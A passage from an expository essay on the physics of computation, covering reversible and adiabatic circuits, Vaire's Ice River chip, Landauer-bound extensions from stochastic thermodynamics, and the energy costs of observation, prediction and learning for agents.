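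Particular tasks often have much better solutions. In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), Erik Demaine and colleagues measured algorithms by the number of bits they erase, as well as by the time and memory they use. They showed that basic parts of a program, such as its control logic and memory allocation, can run without erasing anything and use only a constant factor more time and memory. They also rewrote standard algorithms for sorting, searching networks and finding shortest paths so that they erase little. They call such algorithms semi-reversible, because the programmer can still erase a few bits where avoiding it would take too much time or memory. An agent that plans with a map needs algorithms like these, so it could probably avoid the worst of the general trade-offs.

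### Paying with slowness

A program that erases nothing can still run on hardware that wastes energy at every step. Ordinary chips store a bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with a high voltage V for 1 and zero for 0. To write a 1, the chip connects the capacitor to a supply at the full voltage. Current flows in, and the resistance of the wires and transistors turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the capacitance. A lower resistance doesn't help, because the current is then larger. When the chip later writes a 0, it turns the ½CV² stored on the capacitor into heat as well.

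An adiabatic circuit instead raises the supply voltage gradually, so that it is never far ahead of the voltage on the capacitor. If the capacitor charges evenly over a time t, the current is CV/t, and the heat in a resistance R is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the circuit's characteristic charging time. Doubling t halves the heat, and a ramp lasting 20 times RC produces a tenth of the heat of sudden charging.

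The supply can recover the energy afterwards by ramping down in the same way, but only if it starts at the capacitor's voltage. If it starts at V and the capacitor is at zero, current rushes in again. The circuit therefore needs a separate record of whether the bit is 0 or 1, which is why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, a white paper from a London start-up, explains that its circuits keep inputs and outputs long enough to reclaim the energy.

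Designers can make up for the slowness with more hardware. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, saying that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. She must mean the power, since each operation loses half as much energy and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two half-speed chips therefore do the work of one full-speed chip at half the power. By the same rule, a hundredfold saving takes a hundred chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. This suits work that many chips can share, such as examining separate branches of a plan, but it helps much less when each step depends on the one before and the answer is urgent.

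### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Michael Frank, an engineer, has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, when he tested reversible circuits at MIT. He later led research on them at Sandia National Laboratories, and in 2024 he joined Vaire. The company tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports Frank's claim that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. That supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. It provides the gradual voltage ramps and serves as the clock.

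Vaire measures success by a recovery factor, the energy delivered to the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost. A conventional circuit has a factor of 1, and a circuit with a factor of 2 recovers half its energy. At 500 megahertz, Vaire's Ice River chip reached a factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, so it recovered 44 and 29 per cent of the energy respectively. These figures come from Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times. Vaire's technology white paper and its companion, *A software-first paradigm for computing architectures*, give no measured recovery factor. The adder figure is consistent with a Science News report that the chip drew around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

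Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which would account for the company's earlier claim, reported by Kahn (2025) in Fortune, that its technology could halve the electricity used for many computations. It is also unclear what the lower figure refers to, because other coverage of the test describes the second circuit as a shift register, which passes bits along a line without combining them. If so, Vaire has demonstrated energy recovery while moving bits but not while calculating with them. Earley told eeNews Europe that the chip had both kinds of circuit, and that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator.

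The comparison was also with a conventional power supply driving similar circuits, which is easier to beat than the best conventional chip for the job. Earley said that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area, which suggests that the first was not competitive. The German technology magazine t3n (2026) was still describing a promising component that would have to be followed by further demonstrators.

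These results often appear alongside a much larger number, a potential 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency from reversible computing. The article on SoylentNews cites Frank's research at Sandia for this figure, which is an upper limit, and says the gain is probably 10 or 15 years away on Vaire's road map. A circuit with a recovery factor of 4,000 would lose 0.025 per cent of its energy in each cycle, whereas Ice River's circuit, which may have been an adder, lost 71 per cent.

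Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes simulations behind estimates of this size. In a simple circuit with rather old, large transistors, a conventional design would have lost over 10⁻¹⁴ joules per device in each cycle. An adiabatic design could lose as little as 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about a five-thousandth as much. Reversible circuits need more parts for the same function, but the simulated saving was still over 99 per cent after allowing for this. No measurement yet confirms these figures. Even the simulated adiabatic loss is about 700 times the Landauer bound, so for now nearly all the expected saving would come from reducing ordinary electrical waste rather than the heat of erasure.

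Vaire plans to use reversible circuits only for repetitive arithmetic, such as the matrix multiplications in AI models, and conventional circuits for control. Programs would run unchanged, so the computer would presumably still erase data wherever a program overwrites it. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs a computing company and has no connection with Vaire, told Science News that the company was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, thought the technology would take a long time to become mainstream because adiabatic computing is slow and the extra chips are expensive.

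### Errors, leaks and clocks

Critics have long pointed out that real computers make mistakes, and that correcting a mistake erases information. A correction leaves the computer in the right state whether it started in the right state or the wrong one, so the result doesn't show which it was. Reversible programs badly need such corrections, because an error during the forward run can prevent the backward run from returning the memory to blank.

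This rules out a computer that never erases anything, but the erasure can produce very little heat. The computer has to erase only the information about which errors occurred, and there is little of it if errors are rare. With one error in a billion operations, the computer erases about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per operation. Thermal errors become exponentially rarer as the energy barrier between 0 and 1 rises, and a barrier of about 21 kT is enough to reduce them to one in a billion. An adiabatic circuit can recover most of the energy it uses to raise such a barrier.

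Leakage is a more serious difficulty in practice. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, and the longer an operation takes, the more energy escapes. The loss per operation is then roughly

A/t + Bt,

where A depends on resistance and B on leakage. Suppose that in a one-nanosecond operation the first term is 100 units and the second is 1. Slowing down tenfold cuts the total from 101 units to 20, but slowing down another tenfold brings it back up to 101. The best this circuit can do is about a fivefold saving. Better transistors would leak less, so the optimum is a property of the hardware and not a law of nature, but for any given chip it puts an end to the bargain of less heat for more time.

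The clock also loses energy, because the coil in its resonator has some resistance. If the resonator returned 99.9 per cent of the energy in each cycle, the saving would be at most a thousandfold, however efficient the logic was. Sandia has designed a resonator that should return more than 99.9 per cent. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Earley showed in 2022 that a reversible computer emits much less heat than a conventional one but must still emit some.

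### Computing by random motion

Bennett also imagined a Brownian computer, which has no clock. Thermal jostling moves its parts at random, forwards and backwards along the sequence of logical steps, and a slight push makes forward moves a little more likely. He gave the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA as a similar example from nature. With a push of 0.01 kT per step, the machine needs about 200 random hops for each step of progress, and each step of progress releases heat equal to about a seventieth of the Landauer bound. When the push is small, the speed is proportional to it, so this machine, like an adiabatic circuit, releases less heat per step the slower it runs.

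John Norton objected in 2013 that a Brownian computer is not thermodynamically reversible. Without a push, it spreads out over its possible stages like a gas expanding into a vacuum, which creates entropy. It also needs something to hold it at the final stage, or it will drift back to earlier ones. He seems to be right, but the amount of entropy is small. For a computation of a million steps, the final stage has to lie about 17 kT below the others in energy for the machine to be there 95 per cent of the time. The machine releases roughly that much heat over the whole computation, about as much as erasing 24 bits. Philipp Strasberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from a detailed model of such machines, in which the total entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Without a push, however, the machine is slow, taking on the order of a trillion hops to complete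 a million steps.

This also helps answer Norton's broader argument that completing any step reliably at the molecular scale creates about 3k of entropy. A Brownian computer doesn't have to complete each step before it begins the next, so it needs that reliability only at the end. A chip with a clock must complete every step, but one tick can drive a million gates together. If Norton's figure applies to the tick and not to each gate, every gate's share is a few millionths of k, far below the k ln 2 that comes with erasing a bit.

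## Why do real computations cost more than the Landauer bound?

Real computers release far more heat than slow, ideal erasers and reversible gates would, so Wolpert and colleagues find the Landauer bound of little use in analysing them. A device can reach the bound only if nothing restricts how it gets from its initial to its final state, and essentially any restriction adds heat. Real computers have to finish on time, repeat the same physical process at every clock tick, and use parts that connect to only a few other parts.

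Stochastic thermodynamics provides the tools for calculating how much more energy real computations use than the Landauer bound. Physicists developed this field over the past few decades to track heat, work and entropy in small, fluctuating systems that may be far from equilibrium.

### Entropy production

The central equation is a piece of bookkeeping:

σ = ΔS + Σ Qᵢ/kTᵢ.

Here ΔS is the change in the computer's own entropy, and Qᵢ is the heat it releases into surroundings at temperature Tᵢ. The entropy production, σ, is the total rise in entropy of the computer and its surroundings. Entropies are in natural-logarithm units, so one bit counts as ln 2, or about 0.69. If the surroundings are all at one temperature T, each unit of σ corresponds to kT of permanently lost work.

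The second law requires σ to be at least zero, which gives the Landauer bound again. When a slow, ideal eraser clears a random bit, ΔS is −0.69 and the heat term is 0.69, so σ is zero. If a faster eraser releases 5 kT, σ is 4.31. A NOT gate erases nothing, so if it releases 5 kT, all of that is entropy production.

A circuit that runs repeatedly on fresh inputs from the same source returns to the same statistical state after each complete run, so ΔS and the bound for the run are both zero. The circuit still gives off heat, and by this accounting all of that heat is entropy production.

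Suppose the relays of Theseus, the maze-learning mouse, hold 40 bits about one maze, are reset, and then hold 40 bits about the next. Over the full cycle ΔS is zero, so the bound is zero too, but the reset still releases at least 40 kT ln 2 of heat. The relays could absorb this heat back from the room if random thermal noise refilled them. Instead, the mouse fills them by copying the walls, so the heat isn't recovered and the zero bound for the cycle is weak.

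### Finishing on time

Several theorems, known as speed limits, relate entropy production to the time available. In the version that Wolpert and colleagues present,

σ ≥ (Σ |p₀ − p_τ|)² / 2A,

where p₀ and p_τ are the probabilities of each state at the start and end, and A is the average number of jumps between states along the way. For the erasure of a random bit the top line equals 1. A bit that hops between its states 50 times during the erasure dissipates at least 0.01 kT, and one that hops 5 times dissipates at least 0.1 kT. If the hopping rate is fixed, a shorter erasure has fewer hops and so a higher minimum.

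For a particle in a double well, Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, worked out the least work W for erasing a bit in time τ:

ln 2 + Var(x)/2Dτ ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/Dτ.

Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position before the erasure, and D measures how fast it diffuses. Their ratio is roughly the time the particle would take to diffuse across the memory on its own. The extra work goes into overcoming friction, which grows with speed. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of four because a fast erasure can stop as soon as the particle is just inside the correct well. The particle then moves half as far at half the speed, so the work done against friction is a quarter as large. A companion paper, *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control* (2020), extends the calculation to erasures that remove only part of the information.

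Proesmans and colleagues assume complete control over the shape of the wells, including sudden jumps that no apparatus could reproduce exactly. They estimate that the bead experiments dissipated three to six times as much energy as the best possible procedure would. Their figures imply that Var(x)/D for the Lyon group's bead was a little under a second. Erasing that bead's bit in a millisecond would therefore take at least about 400 kT. But Var(x)/D depends on what is moving and how far, and in a memory where it is a picosecond, a one-nanosecond erasure need not exceed the Landauer bound by more than 0.002 kT.

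Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, modelled the six-transistor cell that processors use for their fastest memory, and used machine learning to search for the control voltages that erase it with the least dissipation. Longer erasures dissipated more heat because the cell constantly draws power to hold its bit. Their results, extrapolated to an instantaneous erasure, give about 4.7 kT of heat, roughly seven times the Landauer bound, for a cell that ends in the wrong state once in 200 attempts. Erasing ten times faster required only about 0.07 volts more on the control line.

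This doesn't violate the speed limits, because higher voltages make the electrons hop faster, so the number of hops per erasure stays about the same however short the erasure becomes. Basile and Proesmans know of no fundamental law that would forbid this. Their model leaves out engineering problems such as imperfect control and irregularities in the transistors, so it is best read as a counterexample to the idea that faster erasure must dissipate more energy.

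Other finite-time bounds apply to bits with a discrete set of states, classical or quantum. Van Vu and Saito (2022), in *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport*, looked for bounds of this kind that a process could reach at any temperature. Quantum mechanics may also set a minimum time for erasure. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single particle, such as an electron. Their results suggest that erasure takes at least about ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At 300 kelvin that is about 25 femtoseconds, and one clock cycle of a five-gigahertz processor is nearly 8,000 times as long.

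### Inputs the device was not built for

When an eraser built for fair bits clears one that is 1 only a tenth of the time, the heat it wastes is a simple case of mismatch cost. Let q be the distribution of inputs for which a device produces the least entropy, and p the distribution it actually gets. After the operation, these have become q′ and p′. Then

σ(p) = σ(q) + D(p‖q) − D(p′‖q′),

where D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) measures how far p departs from q and is zero only if they are the same. The last two terms together are the mismatch cost. It is never negative, because processing can make two distributions harder to tell apart but never easier.

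For the biased bit, the mismatch cost is 0.37 kT. The opposite mistake wastes more energy. An eraser tuned to bits that are 1 a tenth of the time uses 1.20 kT on a fair bit, of which 0.51 kT is mismatch cost. An eraser tuned to bits that are 1 only one time in a million uses 6.9 kT on a fair bit, ten times the Landauer bound. Tuning an eraser to more lopsided odds increases the energy it wastes on a fair bit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of those odds.

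A logically reversible operation leaves the difference between p and q unchanged, so it has no mismatch cost. The formula applies widely, to quantum as well as classical systems. The remaining term, σ(q), which Wolpert calls the residual entropy production, depends on the details of the hardware.

### The same process at every tick

A clocked computer repeats the same physical process at each tick, so q is the same every time. But the statistics of its state change as the computation runs. Unless they have settled into a steady pattern, the device is mismatched at some ticks.

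A toy machine with three states, a, b and c, shows the size of the effect. At each tick, a stays the same, b moves to a, and c moves to b, so the machine is always in a after two ticks. If the three states are equally likely at the start, the Landauer bound for the whole process is kT ln 3, or 1.10 kT. Both ticks merge a and b, which are equally likely at the first tick, but a is twice as likely as b at the second. The designer can tune the process to only one ratio of a to b. The best compromise is 3 to 2, which adds at least 0.023 kT over the two ticks, or about two per cent. A clocked machine of this kind cannot avoid using this extra energy.

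*Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (Manzano, Kardeş and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to programs whose running time depends on the input. The paper applied it to finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time, such as one that checks whether a binary number is divisible by four. Its lower bounds assume nothing about the circuit except that it repeats itself. Wolpert and colleagues describe a related result that, in one model, the automaton with the fewest states for a given task also produces the least entropy.

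### Parts that ignore each other

Suppose a machine stores two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree nine times out of ten. Once one bit is known, the other has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the pair has 1.47 bits. An ideal machine could erase both while releasing only 1.47 kT ln 2 of heat. But two separate erasers that ignore the correlation release 2 kT ln 2 in total, even if each works perfectly by itself. The wasted heat is 0.53 kT ln 2, about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, which is kT ln 2 times the mutual information between the two bits.

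A better-designed machine would first apply a reversible exclusive-OR gate, which replaces the second bit with a record of whether the two bits differ. That record is 1 only a tenth of the time, and an eraser built for that bias can clear it with less energy. But this requires a connection between the two cells and some knowledge of how they are related.

The same problem affects any memory that holds a world model, because the regularities that make a model useful are correlations between its parts. In a robot's map of a billion cells, walls mostly run straight, so the whole map might have only ten million bits of entropy. If the robot clears the map cell by cell, the minimum energy dissipated is a hundred times what the map's entropy requires. Compressing the map reversibly before clearing it would avoid most of the excess.

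### Noise and wires

Thermal noise makes small devices unreliable, and suppressing it usually means dissipating more. One general result, a thermodynamic uncertainty relation, applies to systems in a steady state that some outside force keeps away from equilibrium. If J is a running count, such as the steps a molecular motor has taken, then

σ ≥ 2⟨J⟩²/Var(J),

where ⟨J⟩ is the average count. A count with a random error of one per cent produces entropy of at least 20,000, which corresponds to 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at room temperature, as much as some 29,000 ideal erasures. A clocked chip isn't in a steady state of this kind, so this version doesn't apply to it directly, though theorists have since extended the relation to other cases.

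In the memory cell that Basile and Proesmans modelled, reliability depends on the driving voltage. With its access transistors shut, the cell needs at least 18 millivolts at room temperature to have two stable states. An erasure just above the minimum voltage needed to retain data dissipates orders of magnitude less energy than one at higher voltages. However, the time the cell retains its bit shrinks exponentially as the voltage falls, so a modest increase in voltage makes the memory far more durable.

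Some computations don't need this reliability. A planner that samples possible futures at random runs on a machine that uses energy to suppress noise, then uses more to imitate it with pseudo-random numbers. Wolpert and colleagues find this slightly absurd, and describe circuits that use thermal noise directly, through bits that take the value 1 with an adjustable probability. Researchers have built such bits from magnetic devices, but as of 2024 nobody had built the version that uses ordinary transistors.

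Moving a bit also takes energy, and in most machines it takes more than changing the bit. A wire has capacitance, so a conventional chip loses ½CV² as heat each time it charges one. With a typical capacitance of 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and a voltage swing of 0.7 volts, sending a signal one millimetre releases about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, some 17 million times the Landauer bound. The heat grows in proportion to the distance. Wolpert and colleagues count communication between components among the major sources of heat in modern computers.

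The energy dissipated in sending a bit is not fixed. Landauer argued in 1996 that it has no unavoidable minimum, although the methods he proposed were thought experiments. Lower voltages and gradual charging reduce the heat, as far as noise and the available time allow.

### Two calculations from 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply this theory to whole algorithms. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, from May, considers fitting a line through the origin, where only the slope is unknown. The machine either calculates the slope with the exact formula or approaches it through many small corrections, as in neural network training. It stores each number in the standard 32-bit format. If the data are normally distributed, each number has about 26.5 bits of entropy. A data point is a pair of these numbers, and has about 51.8 bits of entropy if the line accounts for four times as much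 variance as the noise.

The minimum energy needed to discard a data point is then about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a million points. Keeping the slope barely changes this total because it is a single number. About 90 per cent of the minimum comes from the precision of the stored data, and most of the trailing digits in noisy measurements provide no useful information about the slope. Storing fewer digits would lower the minimum considerably. The Landauer minimum for using the finished model is almost zero, because multiplication by a known slope can be undone, apart from rounding.

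This calculation assumes that the hardware is ideal, that the machine discards its data, and that clearing intermediate results takes no energy. The paper also offers a method for bounding the mismatch cost, but gives no figure in joules for real hardware, since that would depend on physical details it doesn't specify.

In *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, Abeywardena and Draper (2026) calculated the mismatch cost of a program that repairs damaged messages. The sender encodes four bits as seven, and some of the seven symbols get lost on the way. The decoder fills the gaps by passing information back and forth between the symbols and the rules they must satisfy. Even this tiny program has about 4.2 million reachable states. Its mismatch cost at 300 kelvin is about 0.51 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per decoded message, or 180 times the Landauer bound for one bit. Much of the main program's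 share of that cost comes from overwriting a register.

The received word has at most 11 bits of entropy, four for the message and seven for which symbols went missing, so erasing it outright need not take more than 3.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Doing the work step by step on a clocked machine wastes 16 times as much, if the assumptions are right. The main assumption is that the hardware is best suited to having all its states equally likely, which Abeywardena and Draper chose for simplicity and did not derive from a circuit. When they tried another hypothetical device, the main program's highest energy use rose from 0.22 to 0.31 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They also left out memory and data movement, which they note can account for most of the energy used by real systems.

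### Laws with conditions attached

The theorems behind this extra dissipation are laws that hold only under certain conditions. A device must dissipate at least a certain amount of energy if, for example, it has to finish within a set time at a given hopping rate, or if it repeats one process while its statistics change. An engineer can often change the design so that the condition no longer applies, but usually something else gets worse. Connecting memory cells to exploit their correlations, for example, adds wire that must be charged. Of the minimums discussed here, only the Landauer bound applies to every machine.

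They also account for little of the energy that today's hardware wastes. The theoretical minimums for the small devices and programs above mostly range from a fraction of kT to a few hundred kT, while the conventional circuit in Sandia's simulations lost over two million kT per device per cycle. Nearly all the heat of real computers is entropy production, as Wolpert and colleagues say, but this follows from the definition once the heat is so much greater than ΔS, and it doesn't show that the waste is unavoidable. Most of the waste seems to come from charging wires and transistors to voltages far above the thermal noise and then discarding the charge. Basile and Proesmans see no fundamental reason why the energy efficiency of computing, which they say has doubled about every 1.6 years for six decades, could not keep improving for several more decades.

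Mismatch is harder to eliminate by design in an agent, because the right tuning depends on the agent's environment as well as its hardware. Suppose 90% of a sensor's bits are 0 on some days and 90% are 1 on others, with the two kinds of day equally common. The best fixed eraser is built for fair bits, and it wastes an average of 0.37 kT per bit on both kinds of day. To save that energy, the agent would have to find out which kind of day it is.

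## What does it cost to observe and model a changing world?

To find out which kind of day it is, the agent has to observe its surroundings and record what it sees. These records are harder to clear than the intermediate results of a calculation. A program can undo those results by running backwards, but a record of an observation depends on the outside world, which may have changed by the time the agent wants to clear the record.

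*Reversible Agents* (Hanson, 1992) works out what this means for a robot whose hardware erases information only when it has to. The paper, from the proceedings of an IEEE workshop on physics and computation, is a preliminary survey with rough formulas, but it addresses the right question, which is what an agent still needs energy for after reversible hardware has removed the energy needed to calculate.

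### Undoing a measurement

Hanson's robot moves through a maze. Grooves in the floor let it move one square or make a quarter turn without losing energy. Four rods probe for walls, one on each side of its square, and each stores one bit. To undo a reading, the robot goes back to the square and runs the probe in reverse. If the wall hasn't moved, it still determines the stored bit, so the robot can return the bit to blank without erasing anything.

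Suppose the robot's only goal is to eat. It can record every wall it meets, find the food, and then retrace its path, undoing each reading on the way back. At the end, its memory contains the fact that it has eaten but not where, and in the ideal case it has released no heat.

If the walls sometimes move, the robot may return to a square and find that its record no longer matches. It cannot derive the old bit from what it now sees, so it must either store that bit or erase it. Hanson's general rule is that an agent must use memory or energy for whatever it remembers about the past that it could not infer from what it knows and can observe now. If each wall has a one in ten chance of having appeared or disappeared, and walls are as likely to be present as absent, each record leaves an average of 0.47 bits to erase. If the robot knows the whole maze and the law by which the walls move, it can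 calculate the old positions from the new ones and has nothing to erase. In practice, though, small uncertainties about the maze soon grow into large ones.

The robot could use less energy on erasure by running faster, so that fewer walls move before it undoes its readings, but its hardware would then lose more energy to friction. Hanson's better suggestion is to keep raw observations only briefly. When the robot reaches a dead end, it can undo its readings as it backs out, while the walls are still in place, and leave a single tag at the entrance to the passage. A dead-end passage of 20 squares produces 80 wall readings, which one tag can replace. When every way on from a junction has a tag, the robot can replace those tags with one at the entrance to the junction. Walls may move often without opening a dead end, so the tags go out of date less often than the readings, and there are far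 fewer of them to erase. The same approach works for a robot that probes a vibrating floor many times and remembers only how springy it is.

### Goals, finite memory and messages

Some goals take energy that the agent can't recover without undoing what it achieved. A finished bridge has lower entropy than the materials it came from, and the agent must use energy to make that difference. It could recover the energy only by taking the bridge apart. It can, however, take down the scaffolding and recover the energy used for that. Knowledge can be a goal too. A robot whose goal includes remembering where the food was must use enough energy to record the location as precisely as the goal requires.

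An agent with finite memory that runs indefinitely also has to erase something occasionally, even if it ignores the world. Hanson adapted Bennett's checkpoint scheme to this case. The agent computes and uncomputes for a "grand period" of kⁿ cycles, where n is the number of levels in the scheme and k the number of segments at each level. At the end it compresses one stored state as far as possible and erases the compressed state.

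Messages from other agents resemble observations, except that a cooperative sender can unsend them. If two agents keep copies of everything they exchange and their grand periods roughly coincide, they can send each message once and unsend it once without wasting energy. If a message takes longer than a grand period to arrive, one of the agents has to spend energy on it.

To compare the costs, let the agent's state take up S bits, and let friction waste a fraction e of that in each computing unit per cycle. The scheme needs 2n units, so friction wastes 2neS bits per cycle. The periodic erasure wastes qS/kⁿ, where q is the fraction that remains after compression. If the agent takes in fS bits of features per cycle, and a fraction c of them change within a grand period, it wastes another cfS. With the first two costs set equal, outdated features stay below them only if

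f ≲ 2ne/c.

An agent with a billion-bit state, four segments at each of five levels, and compression to a tenth has a grand period of 1,024 cycles. Friction and periodic erasure each waste about 98,000 bits per cycle. If a tenth of its features change within the period, the agent can take in about a million bits of features per cycle, a thousandth of what it holds, before outdated features become its largest source of waste. Lengthening the grand period would reduce the waste from periodic erasure, but more features would change before the agent could undo the calculations that used them. Hanson suspected that outdated features would be the largest source of waste for any agent that takes an ordinary interest in its surroundings.

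Hanson also expected it to matter soon. The entropy lost per logic operation had fallen tenfold every five years for decades, and he forecast that it would drop below one bit by 2015, but it didn't. In 2026, Takahashi and Hayashi still put the energy use of the hardware that trains AI models many orders of magnitude above kT ln 2. With that much friction, the limit on f is so loose that outdated records account for almost none of the heat. Hanson's ranking of the costs therefore applies only to much more efficient future hardware.

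### Memory that no longer predicts

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) derives an exact equation for what a system loses when its surroundings change. The system can be anything that responds to a signal, such as a particle in a double well tilted by an outside influence. Each time step has two parts. First the signal changes from x_t to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t, and this change does work on the system. Then the signal stays fixed while the system adjusts and exchanges heat with its surroundings.

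The most work anyone could get back out of the system depends on its free energy,

F = ⟨E⟩ − kT H(s|x),

where ⟨E⟩ is its average energy and H(s|x) is the entropy its state still has once the signal is known. (Entropies here use natural logarithms.) When the signal changes, the average energy rises by exactly the work W, so the energy terms cancel and the loss is

W_diss = W − ΔF = kT [H(s_t|x_{t+1}) − H(s_t|x_t)].

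Mutual information is I(s;x) = H(s) − H(s|x), and H(s_t) doesn't change while the system stays put. The loss is therefore

W_diss = kT [I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_{t+1})].

The first term is the information the system stores about the present signal, and the second is how much of that information helps predict the next signal. The difference is nonpredictive information, which Still and colleagues call "nostalgia". Each nonpredictive bit wastes kT ln 2 of work.

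Suppose a one-bit memory holds a perfect copy of a signal that flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The copy carries 1 bit of information about the present value and 0.53 bits about the next, so the memory wastes 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy per step. If the signal flipped half the time, the copy would be useless for prediction and the waste would be the full kT ln 2. If it flipped every time, the present value would determine the next and there would be no waste. The waste therefore depends on how well the agent's record predicts the signal, and more frequent change does not always increase it.

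The figure is 0.47 bits for the same reason as with the moving walls. Someone who knows the signal's new value still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the old one. The memory gives off no heat when the signal changes, but the agent can no longer clear it without giving off heat, which is released later when the agent overwrites it. This loss can be temporary, because the equation counts only the signal's next value as the future. If the old value returns later, the record matches the signal again and the agent can clear it without heat after all.

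A less accurate memory can hold more predictive information for each unit of energy it wastes. A copy that is right 90 per cent of the time holds 0.53 bits about the present value and 0.32 bits about the next. It keeps 60 per cent of the perfect copy's predictive information but wastes only 45 per cent as much energy.

Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory and runs at maximum efficiency must be predictive. The memory condition matters because a stone that doesn't respond to the signal has no nonpredictive information and so wastes no energy. Saving energy therefore doesn't by itself require a system to model its surroundings.

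### How much of the waste this explains

The equation gives the loss during the first part of each step, when the signal changes. The system can lose more while it adjusts, so nonpredictive information sets only a minimum for the total loss over a whole run.

The gap can be large. Suppose the signal tilts a double well so that the correct side is always 10 kT lower, and the particle settles completely between changes. After settling, the particle is on the wrong side only once in 22,000 times. But each flip of the signal raises its energy by 10 kT, which it releases as heat when it drops to the other side. With one flip every ten steps, it loses about 1.0 kT per step, three times the minimum. To avoid the excess, the device would have to adjust the wells slowly and start from a tilt that matches the odds of a flip, as in the ideal erasure of a biased bit.

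Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated how close the minimum comes to the total in simple models where both the system and its environment have two states. Nobody has to take a particular device's word for it, since they varied the rates and energies widely. When time is continuous, nonpredictive information accounts for at least a fraction

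1/(1 + κ/k)

of the energy lost, where κ is the rate at which the environment changes and k the rate at which the system responds. A system ten times faster than its environment loses at least 91 per cent of its wasted energy this way. For one ten times slower, the share can be as low as 9 per cent. The slower of the system's two jumps largely determines k, so a deep double well counts as a slow system, because the particle hardly ever climbs out of the lower side. Quenneville and Sivak expect the formula to hold for systems with more states but did not prove it.

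Still and colleagues assume that the system starts in equilibrium and that its next state depends only on its present state and the signal. They also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, which suits a thermometer better than a robot. *Energy and information flows in autonomous systems* (Ehrich and Sivak, 2023) reviews what happens when influence runs both ways. One part of a system can then absorb heat and seem to break the second law, as the gas does in Szilard's engine, and the apparent violation disappears only when the other part is included. The equation therefore doesn't give a reliable minimum for an agent that acts. Hanson's rule doesn't have this limitation, because it relies only on the fact that no physical process, in the agent or outside it, can merge two histories into one without leaving a trace somewhere.

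Ehrich and Sivak also give a version for a sensor that runs continuously. Once it has settled into a steady state, it gains information about the signal exactly as fast as its old information goes out of date. The heat it releases per second is at least kT times this rate, which they call the learning rate. In simple models, sensors with higher learning rates also hold more information about the signal at any given moment. But they cite work by Rory Brittain and colleagues showing that, when the environment has more structure or the sensor affects it, designing for the highest learning rate can produce a worse sensor. The minimum heat depends on how fast a sensor has to replace its information, rather than on how much it holds.

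### The cost of learning a rule

Most of what an agent knows is regularities it has learned, such as which sounds mean danger, rather than a copy of the latest signal. It stores these regularities in something that changes more slowly. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, Goldt and Seifert (2016) found a limit on this kind of learning in a model of a single neuron.

The neuron receives patterns of activity from N other neurons and has to learn whether to fire for each one. The correct answers are random and fixed, and the neuron learns them by adjusting N weights, the strengths of its connections. Thermal noise jostles each weight, and a spring-like force pulls it back towards zero. The neuron's answers are noisy too. Goldt and Seifert proved that the information its answers carry about the correct ones, I, satisfies

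I ≤ ΔS + Q/kT,

where ΔS is the rise in the entropy of the weights and Q the heat they release while learning. With many patterns and weights, one adds up each quantity over all of them.

In the simplest case, one weight learns one answer. The learning rule pushes the weight up if the neuron should fire when its input fires, and down if it should not. Suppose the push moves the weight by four times the width of its random fluctuations. The neuron then gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time. A sudden push releases 8 kT of heat. A push that builds up over a period 100 times the weight's natural response time releases 0.16 kT, and an infinitely slow push releases none.

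The entropy term remains, even though learning now seems to require no energy. Before learning, the weight fluctuates around zero. Afterwards it fluctuates around one of two values, and someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell which, so its entropy has risen by almost one bit. Learning uses up the weight's orderliness much as writing uses up an agent's blank memory. Returning the weight to its original condition without reference to the answer would release at least kT ln 2 of heat.

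Goldt and Seifert define the efficiency of learning as I divided by the right-hand side of the inequality. With large numbers of patterns and weights, the "fire together, wire together" rule never reaches an efficiency of 1, even when it acts infinitely slowly, partly because it uses the information in the patterns poorly. Their limit holds for any learning rule without feedback. A sequel, *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017), finds the same kind of limit for a network that learns a rule from a teacher's examples, whether it gets them all at once or one at a time.

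### Who pays for the blank memory?

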